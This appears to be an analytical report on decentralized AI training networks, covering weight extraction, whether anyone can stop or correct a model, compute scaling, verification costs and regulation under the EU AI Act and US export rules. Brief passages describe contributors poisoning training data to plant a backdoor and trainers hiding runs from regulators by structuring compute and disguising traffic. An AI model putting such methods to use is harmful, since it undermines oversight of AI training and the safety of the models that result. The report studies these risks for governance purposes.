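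An attacker could also collect the stages one at a time. One defence is to keep changing the weights on either side of the boundary between stages. If one stage ends by multiplying by a matrix A and the next begins by multiplying by B, the network can replace them with RA and BR⁻¹, where R is a random invertible matrix. The result is the same, because BR⁻¹RA = BA, but an old copy of one stage no longer works with a new copy of the other. This doesn't help if the attacker can get every stage at the same time.

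Pluralis-8B was extractable, since Pluralis had all the weights. If nobody could extract the weights of a future network, outsiders would have to judge the model from its answers. Long argues in reply that an open training process matters more than access to the weights, because it prevents poisoning. That seems too optimistic, because a contributor can train on other data even when the official dataset is public, and researchers looking for a hidden response would want the weights.

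### Should anyone be able to stop a model?

A single owner gives governments, investors and thieves a single target. *Is Decentralized AI About to Have a Moment?* (Jones, 2026) cites an export control directive that took two of the most capable AI models offline worldwide in one evening. Long compares losing access to such models with being refused access to the internet. He also argues that the public can't rely on companies to keep spending huge sums on models and giving them away.

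People can keep using a published model after its developer withdraws it, even if it was trained in a single data centre. Decentralized training also lets them make the next model without that developer. Today's networks would still be fairly easy to disrupt. Two keys can change Bittensor's rules, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that all of Gauntlet's communication passes through a cloud provider. Contributors could change providers or copy the blockchain's software, much as Subnet 3 found a new operator, but they would have to organize this under pressure.

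The case against dispersed control is that somebody may need to stop or correct a model. If testers find a hidden response two-thirds of the way through a run, a company can pause training, return to an earlier checkpoint and delete the later ones. In the runs so far, operators have made the important corrections. Prime Intellect restarted INTELLECT-1 from a checkpoint when four nodes dropped out, and Covenant AI reduced the step size when Covenant-72B stopped improving. Under Bittensor's planned rules, a disputed decision could take nine days, which is about 600 rounds at Covenant-72B's pace, or a tenth of the run.

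A network could set some rules in advance for when to stop training. Psyche's contract already pauses training when too many clients leave, and a similar contract could pause it when the model fails a safety test. Someone would still have to choose the test and report the result honestly, and the test would catch only the dangers they had thought of.

A boycott by contributors would stop an open run that uses Gauntlet only if nearly everyone joined or the token's price collapsed as a result. Gauntlet divides a pool of pay among whoever takes part, so if the pool stays the same size, each departure raises the pay of those who remain and attracts replacements. This weakens the argument supporters can also make for open networks, that a company might keep training a dangerous model to stay ahead of its competitors, whereas each contributor to an open run is free to leave.

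Unextractable weights would make it easier to withdraw a finished model, because everyone with a copy of one stage could agree to delete it and so disable the model. A small group could also do this for bad reasons, which is the kind of control that decentralization is supposed to prevent. With open weights, no group can withdraw the model, and a correction reaches only the people who choose to install it.

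## Whether open networks can reach frontier scale

The question of who could stop an open network's model matters most if such a network can train a frontier model. For that, four things have to hold at the same time:

- The network can gather enough computing power.
- Contributors can exchange updates over the internet quickly enough.
- Dividing the training among thousands of contributors does little harm to the model.
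- Checking their work stays affordable.

### How far behind the open runs are

The table compares the estimated training compute of four decentralized runs with that of xAI's Grok 4. The estimates for the decentralized runs assume six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations (FLOP) | Grok 4's total divided by this |
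|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72.7B | 1.1T | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
| Consilience-40B | 40B | 1.2T | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10B | 1T | 6.0 × 10²² | 8,300 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6B | 500B | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 |

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated when decentralized training might catch up with frontier training, starting from a gap of about 1,000-fold in computing power. The largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year by Epoch AI's calculation, while frontier runs grew about 5-fold a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years, though Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half. But Epoch AI thought it unlikely that decentralized developers would gather enough computing power to catch up this decade.

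Decentralized runs in 2026 have fallen short of the 20-fold annual growth rate. Epoch AI put the largest decentralized runs at up to 6 × 10²³ operations, so another twentyfold rise would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ by December 2026. Covenant-72B, which had already started when Epoch AI wrote, still appears to be the largest. It used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which finished 16 months before the Covenant-72B report came out. This implies growth of about 5 times a year, the same as the frontier's, which would not close the gap. If the months since the report are included, the rate falls below 3 times a year.

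Records like this rise in jumps, so one large run could change the trend. Subnet 3's next model has about 110 billion parameters. If it uses all of them for every token and trains on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, training will take about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That would be three times Covenant-72B's total but well short of the 20-fold trend.

Grok 4 is also an old point of comparison. xAI released it in July 2025, and the leading developers rarely disclose the training compute of their newer models. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI data shows frontier training compute still growing exponentially up to August 2026. At fivefold annual growth, the largest runs would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ operations by December 2026.

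Data centres of roughly the right size exist. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could perform 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days at the speed Epoch AI estimated for it in 2025. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) found that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months. The gap between open networks and the frontier is therefore probably closer to 10,000-fold than 1,000-fold, and closing it would take six to seven years at Epoch AI's original growth rates.

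### Finding the processors

Covenant-72B's network performed about 6.9 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, based on details given by Lidin and colleagues. An average round lasted about 21 minutes and had 16.9 contributors, who each trained on 11.8 million tokens. At that speed, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 230 years. Finishing it in 100 days would require about 14,000 such contributors, with a total of about 114,000 B200 processors.

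Epoch AI put the same network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The calculation from Lidin and colleagues' figures gives a thirteenth of that speed, which makes the network more than 4,000 times slower than the data centre. Counting the contributors whose updates the validator left out would raise the network's speed by less than 50%.

Enough processors exist, since the 114,000 B200s would be less than 2% of the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that stock at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centres held about 300,000 each. Epoch AI compared an open network with two earlier networks to judge how much of the stock it could attract.

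Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates the movements of proteins. At its peak it ran at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is similar to the number used to train GPT-4 but only 4% of the number used for Grok 4. Bitcoin's miners, who work for pay, have built equipment worth about $30 billion. Their machines can't train a model, but the same money would buy a data centre that could perform a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

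From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that open networks could train with 50 to 5,000 times more computation than in 2025, and that fast growth could last another three to six years. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. If its computation grew 20-fold a year, a network would reach the lower limit in 1.3 years and the upper limit in 2.8. Three to six years would be right for 4-fold annual growth, which is the rate at which the gap with the frontier closes, so Epoch AI may have confused the two rates. Even at the upper limit, the network would still be about 20 times behind the frontier.

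#### Is any of this compute spare?

Epoch AI points out that many AI chips could be idle for long periods. If open networks could use these chips, the networks would pay little more than the cost of electricity. But a server with eight B200s is data-centre equipment that its owner can usually rent out by the hour. A contributor who brings one to an open run either pays to rent it or, as its owner, gives up the rental income.

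Gaming cards are better candidates, but even Pluralis-8B's contributors don't seem to have relied mainly on home computers, and many were probably renting servers. Avraham and colleagues report that the median machine had 504 gigabytes of system memory, many times more than an ordinary gaming computer. The share of connected machines using the L40S, a data-centre card, rose from 29% in late May to 35% in late June, while the share using the RTX 4090, a gaming card, fell from 32% to 9%.

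The number of people was small too, with applications from only 612 internet addresses. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 675,000 machines like those used to train Pluralis-8B to finish in 100 days.

### Sending the updates

Epoch AI is optimistic about bandwidth because INTELLECT-1 used only infrequent exchanges and 8-bit numbers, and other techniques are available. Using 4-bit numbers and sending only a quarter of each update's entries would allow a model eight times larger over the same connections. A larger model needs proportionally more text, so the run could use 64 times as much computation. Sending the update in pieces while training continues would allow the model to double in size again, which would quadruple the computation. Together these changes would support a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. SparseLoCo already compresses much more heavily than this, so the limit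 should be higher.

In a pipeline, doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the size of the activations sent between stages but roughly quadruples the computation in each stage. Machines training a larger model therefore spend a smaller share of their time communicating.

The number of contributors creates a separate problem from the size of the model. Each Covenant-72B contributor downloaded every selected update, and each update was about 2 gigabytes. With 14,000 contributors, each would have to download about 28 terabytes per round. Even at 500 megabytes per second, downloading the results of 20 minutes of training would take almost 16 hours.

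A large network would therefore have to combine the updates before sending them out. A central server could do this, but contributors would have to trust it. Contributors could also combine the updates among themselves, as in INTELLECT-1's ring, but then nobody would see the individual updates unless the network added a separate way to inspect them. Bandwidth probably doesn't rule out a frontier run, but the network would have to give up Covenant-72B's simple arrangement, in which everyone can read everyone else's file.

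Memory is another obstacle. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run with as much compute as Grok 4's would produce a model with about 2 trillion parameters. Its weights and optimizer state would take up 24 terabytes, far more than the GPU memory of a server with eight B200s. Each contributor would need many servers, or the network would have to split the model into stages.

### What a larger group does to the model

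Epoch AI's sixfold estimate for 10,000 contributors is based on the rule that each eightfold increase in contributors multiplies the computation needed by 1.5. Reaching 10,000 takes about 4.4 such increases, and 1.5^4.4 is about 6.

The rule draws on Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, who tested DiLoCo with up to eight copies of the model. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, tested up to 96 copies and found much larger losses with AdamW, the optimizer that most open runs use. They trained a 512-million-parameter model on the same total amount of text regardless of the number of copies, which exchanged updates every 30 steps. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.646, while training with 96 copies reached 2.958. A 178-million-parameter model with ordinary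 training reached a lower loss than the 96 copies did, 2.880, using about an eighth of the computation.

Comparing the two model sizes also shows roughly how much extra computation it takes to lower the loss. The table gives the resulting estimates of how many times as much computation each group would need to match ordinary training with the same optimizer. SOAP and SPlus are newer optimizers.

| Copies of the model | Epoch AI's rule | AdamW | SOAP | SPlus |
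|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 96 | 2.4 | 16 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

With AdamW, the rule is accurate for eight copies but far too optimistic for 96. SPlus does much better. Belilovsky and colleagues attribute this mainly to noise in the updates. AdamW concentrates the noise in a few directions, where it can overwhelm the average, while SPlus spreads it more evenly. However, SOAP and SPlus need more memory.

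SPlus looks less impressive next to the best ordinary result, which a centralized developer can get with SOAP. Ordinary training with SOAP reached 2.563, while 96 copies with SPlus reached 2.663. By the same estimate, the 96 copies would need about 2.4 times as much computation to catch up.

Changing how the network averages updates also helps. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) tested IsoLoCo, which stops a few strong directions from dominating the averaged update. With 128 copies of a 178-million-parameter model, the loss was 9.7% higher than in ordinary training with IsoLoCo and 16.5% higher with DiLoCo.

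There are two reasons to expect smaller losses in a frontier run. First, Charles and colleagues found that the penalty for using eight copies fell from 3.9% for a model with 35 million parameters to 1.1% for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, the largest model did slightly better than with ordinary training. Second, Belilovsky and colleagues divided a fixed batch of text among 96 copies, so each had only about ten passages per step. A Covenant-72B contributor had 192, which makes each update less noisy.

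But nobody has published a test with thousands of contributors, and these experiments left out compression, dishonest contributors and machines that drop out. The penalty for 10,000 contributors could be smaller than Epoch AI's factor of six, or many times larger.

### Checking thousands of contributors

Suppose a validator using Gauntlet tests an update on 100,000 tokens of assigned text and 100,000 tokens of random text, before and after applying it. A forward pass takes two of training's six operations per parameter per token, so scoring a contributor who trained on 11.8 million tokens takes

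(4 × 2 × 100,000) / (6 × 11,800,000) ≈ 1.1%

as much computation as the training did. The number of parameters cancels out, so a larger model doesn't raise the percentage as long as each contributor still processes the same amount of text per round. If contributors keep the same hardware while the model grows, they process less text and the percentage rises.

To score all 14,000 contributors in every round, the validator would need about 160 servers like the contributors' own. A network of this size could afford that, but each additional independent validator would need another 160. If a validator scored only five contributors per round, as in Templar-1B, each contributor would be scored once every 41 days on average, so most would be scored only two or three times in a 100-day run.

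Repeating the work takes more compute. Rerunning a random 5% of a run the size of Grok 4's would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, about 50 times as many as training Covenant-72B took. The share stays at 5% however large the run is, so a network with enough compute for the training probably has enough for the checks. Giving every job to two contributors, as Verde does, would at least double the compute needed.

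Repeating a contributor's work also requires moving more data as models grow. For a model the size of Covenant-72B, the network would have to move about 870 gigabytes of weights and optimizer state, plus the contributor's private buffer, for each piece of work it repeated.

The risk of sabotage is harder to estimate. If 1% of 14,000 contributors were malicious, 140 people could each train the model on 250 poisoned documents, which was enough to install a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' tests. A frontier model would also be a more valuable target than any open model so far.

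### Who would pay

On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each of Covenant-72B's 6,190 rounds. If each had eight B200s, they used about 430,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour, that comes to $1.3 million, and a run 1,000 times larger would cost about $1.3 billion.

Bittensor pays contributors in tokens, so the people who buy those tokens cover much of the cost. The subsidy can be generous for a small run. When Covenant AI's founder sold 37,000 TAO for about $10 million in April 2026, one TAO was worth about $270. At that price, the 28 TAO a day that top Templar miners reportedly earned would be worth about $7,600, or 13 times the assumed rent for a server with eight B200s. (The two figures come from different times, so this is only a rough guide.)

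Tokens probably couldn't support a frontier run in the same way. At $270 per TAO, $1.3 billion is 4.8 million TAO, or 48,000 a day for 100 days. Contributors who rent their servers would have to sell most of these tokens to pay their bills. They would sell more every day than Covenant AI's founder sold in total when he left, and the price would probably fall. Buyers would also need a reason to hold the tokens, but a model that anyone can download for free brings in little money.

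Pluralis proposes an unextractable model, which contributors could charge for. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) also cites an encouraging precedent: volunteers with consumer hardware finished a run in 22 days that would have taken a server with eight V100 processors more than three months. The run shows that people will lend their machines to a project they like, but it was a tiny fraction of frontier scale.

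Donors are another possible source of computing power. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open project that runs on computing donated by the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses 23 billion of them for each token. With 18 trillion tokens, the run should take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B. Open Athena planned to finish pretraining on 1 December 2026. The project publishes its code, experiments and training logs, so outsiders can follow the work without supplying hardware, and nobody has to check strangers' updates. For people who mainly want open models, a project like this is a serious alternative to open networks, although it depends on a rich donor.

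### After pretraining

A frontier model also needs reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, and strangers can do much of this work more easily than pretraining. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* notes that synthetic training text and answers for reinforcement learning are easier to produce in parallel than pretraining updates. Each machine can work alone, and the network can check the answers with methods such as TOPLOC. As frontier developers spend more of their computation on this work, open networks could supply a larger share of the computation a frontier model needs.

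Each machine has to run the whole model or split it with nearby machines, so most gaming GPUs can't take part if the model is very large. The network also needs a strong model to start from. INTELLECT-2 started from another developer's published weights, and a network that does the same can get close to the frontier only as long as someone keeps publishing strong enough models.

The developers of open runs have often done post-training themselves. Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned Covenant-72B outside the network, on 14.8 billion tokens. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect used a centralized setup for INTELLECT-3, its larger successor to INTELLECT-2. These choices suggest that a single cluster was more convenient even for companies that favour decentralization, though they don't show that open post-training is impossible.

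### Fewer, larger contributors

Sceptics can argue that the overheads multiply. Suppose a network needs 2.4 times as much computation because of its size, discards 31% of its updates as Covenant-72B did, and repeats 5% of the work. It would need about 3.7 times as much computation as a centralized developer for the same model. The network could still be economical if contributors supplied idle processors for about a quarter of the normal price, but not if they rented servers at the market rate. A centralized developer can also keep adding processors without this loss of model quality.

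Open networks might be worthwhile even if they don't win on cost. Brukhman (2026), in *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, argues that people who see AI as a contest between the United States and China overlook a third competitor. An open network might also be valuable well behind the frontier. If the leaders' computation grows 5 times a year, a developer with a hundredth of it is about three years behind, and its published models could still be useful to many people. Epoch AI expects open networks to stay behind the frontier but thinks they could produce larger open models than would otherwise exist.

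The best technical evidence for much larger runs comes from inside a single company. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a system that splits a training run among groups of processors called learners. A central program combines their updates without waiting for all of them, so one learner's failure doesn't stop the others. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, 16 learners spent 86% of their time on useful work, compared with 40% for a single group that could shrink and grow as chips failed. In smaller, real training runs, the models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, and later training worked normally.

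Sixteen contributors with about 7,000 B200s each could do as much computation in 100 days as Grok 4's training required. With so few contributors, the model would lose little quality, each contributor could download the others' updates, and their work would be easy to check. But only large companies, governments and a few universities could supply 7,000 B200s. They would know one another and could rely on contracts, so they would have little use for open admission or payment in tokens.

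## What the law can reach when training has no single owner

A centralized frontier run is hard to hide. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) estimate that the largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use. Such a site needs permits, a large grid connection and tens of thousands of chips from a few suppliers. Many proposals for overseeing AI therefore start with the data centre. Regulators would find the few sites that are large enough, learn who owns them and, if necessary, order the owners to stop. Epoch AI points out that many of these proposals only work if training over the internet stays far behind the frontier.

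Open networks weaken the physical part of this plan. Electricity companies and internet providers would have had little reason to notice the training of Covenant-72B. In an average round, about 24 servers submitted updates, possibly from 24 different buildings. At roughly 14 kilowatts each, they would have drawn about a third of a megawatt in total. Averaged over a round, each server uploaded about 12 megabits per second, similar to a high-quality video stream, and downloaded about 200.

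A permissionless run can't be secret, because it has to attract strangers. Covenant AI announced its run, and the registrations were on a public ledger, so an authority could have found the run easily but would have had trouble finding the machines. Someone who wanted to train a model in secret would do better to rent servers from several cloud companies, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. This uses the same low-communication methods as open networks but poses a different problem for regulators.

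### Covenant-72B under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and more on those whose models pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Under European Commission guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Covenant-72B, which took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, and Consilience-40B exceed this compute threshold, but INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B don't.

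The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, though the Commission can change this threshold or designate a model below it. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that amount. Its network would have taken more than four and a half years to reach the threshold at its actual speed.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of open-source models may be exempt from some of the duties. Covenant-72B should qualify, since its weights are public under an Apache licence. Its provider would then not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It would still need to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

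Summarizing the training data and carrying out a copyright policy are both harder in an open run. Lidin and colleagues can describe the official dataset, which has about 1.09 trillion tokens from DCLM, a public collection of web pages, and 14.2 billion tokens of other material for the final rounds. But Gauntlet's contributors could also use their own text without recording it. The operator's summary could then be accurate for the official dataset but incomplete for the model, and its copyright policy wouldn't cover the unrecorded text either. The memory test that Choi and colleagues developed wouldn't solve this, because it has trouble detecting extra data.

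Above the systemic-risk threshold, the open-source exemption no longer applies. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Every Covenant-72B contributor had the full weights on a machine that the operator didn't control. An operator could hardly promise to protect those machines without deciding who may supply them, and the run would then be whitelisted.

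### Who counts as the provider

The Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, even free of charge. Covenant AI designed the run, named the model and published it, so it is the obvious provider. The contributors and validators helped to develop the model but didn't release it under their names. Bittensor supplied the payment system and Hugging Face hosts the files, which wouldn't normally make either a provider. This fits the Commission's guidelines, under which the provider of a joint project is usually its coordinator, though this depends on the case.

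It is less clear who the provider is if the operator leaves before the model is finished. A contributor who then completes the training and publishes the model might be the provider, even if the public knows them only by a cryptographic key.

The guidelines are also hard to apply to contests between complete models, like Teutonic's. Someone who modifies a model becomes its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Teutonic-I was the product of 203 winning challenges, so a typical winner probably added far less than that. Responsibility would most likely fall on whoever published the final model under the Teutonic name. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, says to expect further changes as the technology develops, and one of these could sensibly address joint training.

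An authority may be unable to reach a provider even after identifying it. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Providers outside the EU normally have to appoint a representative there, but providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk level are exempt. The Commission might therefore have nobody in the EU to contact about a model like Covenant-72B.

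### Where an authority could still intervene

An authority that couldn't reach the provider could turn to the companies and people the run depends on. For a run like Covenant-72B, these are the main ones.

| Who | What an authority could demand | What could continue anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Records, safety tests, an end to the run | Training by contributors who have copies |
| Cloud storage company | Customer records, closure of the storage accounts | Exchanges through another company |
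| Model and code hosts | Removal of weights and software | Use of copies that people have already downloaded |
| Token exchanges | Sellers' identities, an end to trading | Private sales and unpaid work |
| Owners and renters of GPU servers | Customer checks, refusal to serve the run | Work on machines in other countries |
| Services that run the model | Safeguards, or withdrawal of the model | Use on private hardware |

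Cloud storage was the weakest point while Covenant-72B was training. Contributors exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage service. If Cloudflare had closed their accounts, the exchange would have stopped within one round and could have resumed only after they moved to another company.

Exchanges matter because they let paid contributors turn their tokens into money. Regulated exchanges in the EU and the United States must check their customers' identities, so an authority could identify some of the contributors. If the large exchanges stopped trading the token, many paid contributors would probably leave. Delisting would affect a volunteer run like INTELLECT-1 much less, and it would not affect a finished model.

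Server owners are easier to identify in a run like Covenant-72B, which needs data-centre equipment. A network that accepts gaming graphics cards could include thousands of private owners. For Pluralis-8B, however, an authority would only have needed to reach the operator.

Once the weights are public, the best remaining targets are the companies that run the model for others. Kryś and colleagues argue that serving an open model to many people takes specialised computers, usually in data centres, which gives governments a place to intervene. They note that a single Apple desktop with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The much smaller Covenant-72B would take up about 36 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. An authority could therefore limit large public services, but it couldn't do much about a small group using the model privately.

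### The US rule on remote access to chips

A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers one way of using other people's processors, which is renting them remotely. For years, companies that couldn't legally import advanced American chips could rent them in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, that the export rules didn't cover supplying grid or cloud computing. The new rule narrows that exception.

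The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. If a data centre starts serving such companies later, its owner or operator may need a licence then.

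Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, based on Nvidia's published speeds.

- The threshold is about 333 B200s.
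- One server with eight B200s reaches 2.4% of it.
- All the servers that submitted updates in an average Covenant-72B round reach about 59% of it.

The whole Covenant-72B network was therefore probably too small for the rule, even if all of its computing had gone to a Chinese company. The rule also applies only if the operator, or another company receiving the computing, has its headquarters or parent company in one of the listed places. A Chinese company that downloads the finished model receives no computing from the network, and the rule doesn't restrict the download. The rule also removes an earlier export category for model weights.

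A larger run organised by a Chinese company would be a harder case. It would pass the threshold with 42 servers like those used for Covenant-72B, but only if regulators added them together. The rule combines "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, including over digital links. Contributors to an open run copy the same model and divide the training between them, but they have different owners and may share nothing else. It isn't clear whether the rule would treat them as linked. The agency is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster encourages companies to address how the rule combines sites.

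The rule also depends on what the supplier knows. The agency expects data centres to check who owns and controls their customers, but the owner of one server may have no way to identify a run's organiser from a cryptographic key alone.

### Proposals for governing decentralized training

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralized training, which has community contributors and no central coordinator. The distinction is useful for policy because the first kind has an obvious owner. But they use INTELLECT-1 as their example of the second kind, even though Prime Intellect controlled its private network. They acknowledge that no training system was yet fully decentralized, and the open runs in 2026 still weren't.

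To detect compute structuring, Kryś and colleagues suggest combining customer checks by cloud companies, workload monitoring, and mechanisms built into chips. They describe work on these methods as preliminary and too slow. Cloud companies could look at how much data a group of processors sends and to which internet addresses, but they would have to share this information to recognise a run split between them. Kryś and colleagues note that a trainer could also disguise the traffic pattern by delaying some exchanges to make their timing irregular.

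A more basic problem is that customer checks that apply only above a compute threshold could miss every contributor, even in a frontier run. Covenant-72B's total compute, divided among an average of 16.9 contributors, comes to about 2.8 × 10²² operations each. A run the size of Grok 4's with 14,000 contributors would need about 3.6 × 10²² from each. Both figures are below the EU's 10²³ threshold. A much lower threshold would cover these contributors, but also many businesses that rent servers for ordinary work. Cloud companies would need to know which run each customer was working on. In a permissionless network, they might learn this from the public ledger if they could connect a customer with a key.

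Mechanisms in chips would have to overcome the same problem as Pluralis's software check, which is that contributors control their own machines. They also wouldn't affect the millions of chips already in use unless manufacturers could add them through updates.

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful because low-communication training doesn't reduce the amount of computing a model needs. They suggest that the controls focus more on memory speed and the connections inside each server. This makes sense because contributors can tolerate slow links between servers but not within them. But such controls would mainly limit contributors in restricted countries, and everyone else could still join.

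Another proposal, discussed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is to counter distributed training by restricting the networking equipment that connects processors. But open runs have already shown that exchanging updates can take little bandwidth. The paper also describes Mueller's objection that AI computing is simply distributed computing, so governing it would require unrealistic control over all such infrastructure. This objection seems too strong for runs like Covenant-72B, which need expensive servers and a few large suppliers. It is more persuasive for a future network of gaming cards without central servers.

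### Whether to make rules now

There is a good case for leaving current runs alone. They are small, their operators are public, and most depend on companies that authorities already know how to contact. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with other models. Covenant-72B adds little risk by that standard because it performs about as well as a model Meta published in 2023. Kryś and colleagues think intervention may be unnecessary if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and society develops adequate defences.

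They also see benefits that heavy regulation could prevent. Decentralized training could make AI less dependent on a few companies and let people contribute private data, such as conversations or recordings from cars, without handing it over to a developer.

The case for preparing early is that laws take years. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. If open runs keep growing about fivefold a year, as they did between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, they will grow more than 600-fold in that much time. They would pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold after about two years, while still far behind the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that within a decade authorities could lose the ability to detect frontier training by physical means. Kryś and colleagues add that open networks would matter more if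 the companies that now publish their weights stopped doing so.

Some preparation would take little effort. The Commission could explain who is responsible when an operator leaves or when contributors publish a model without an operator. Regulators could count the computation of a whole run instead of each customer's share, and ask operators to record which updates entered the model and which text they assigned to contributors. These rules would work for a network with an identifiable operator, and every large run so far has had one. Requiring every contributor to prove their identity would reach further, but it would have the same drawbacks as using verified accounts to defend against Sybil attacks.
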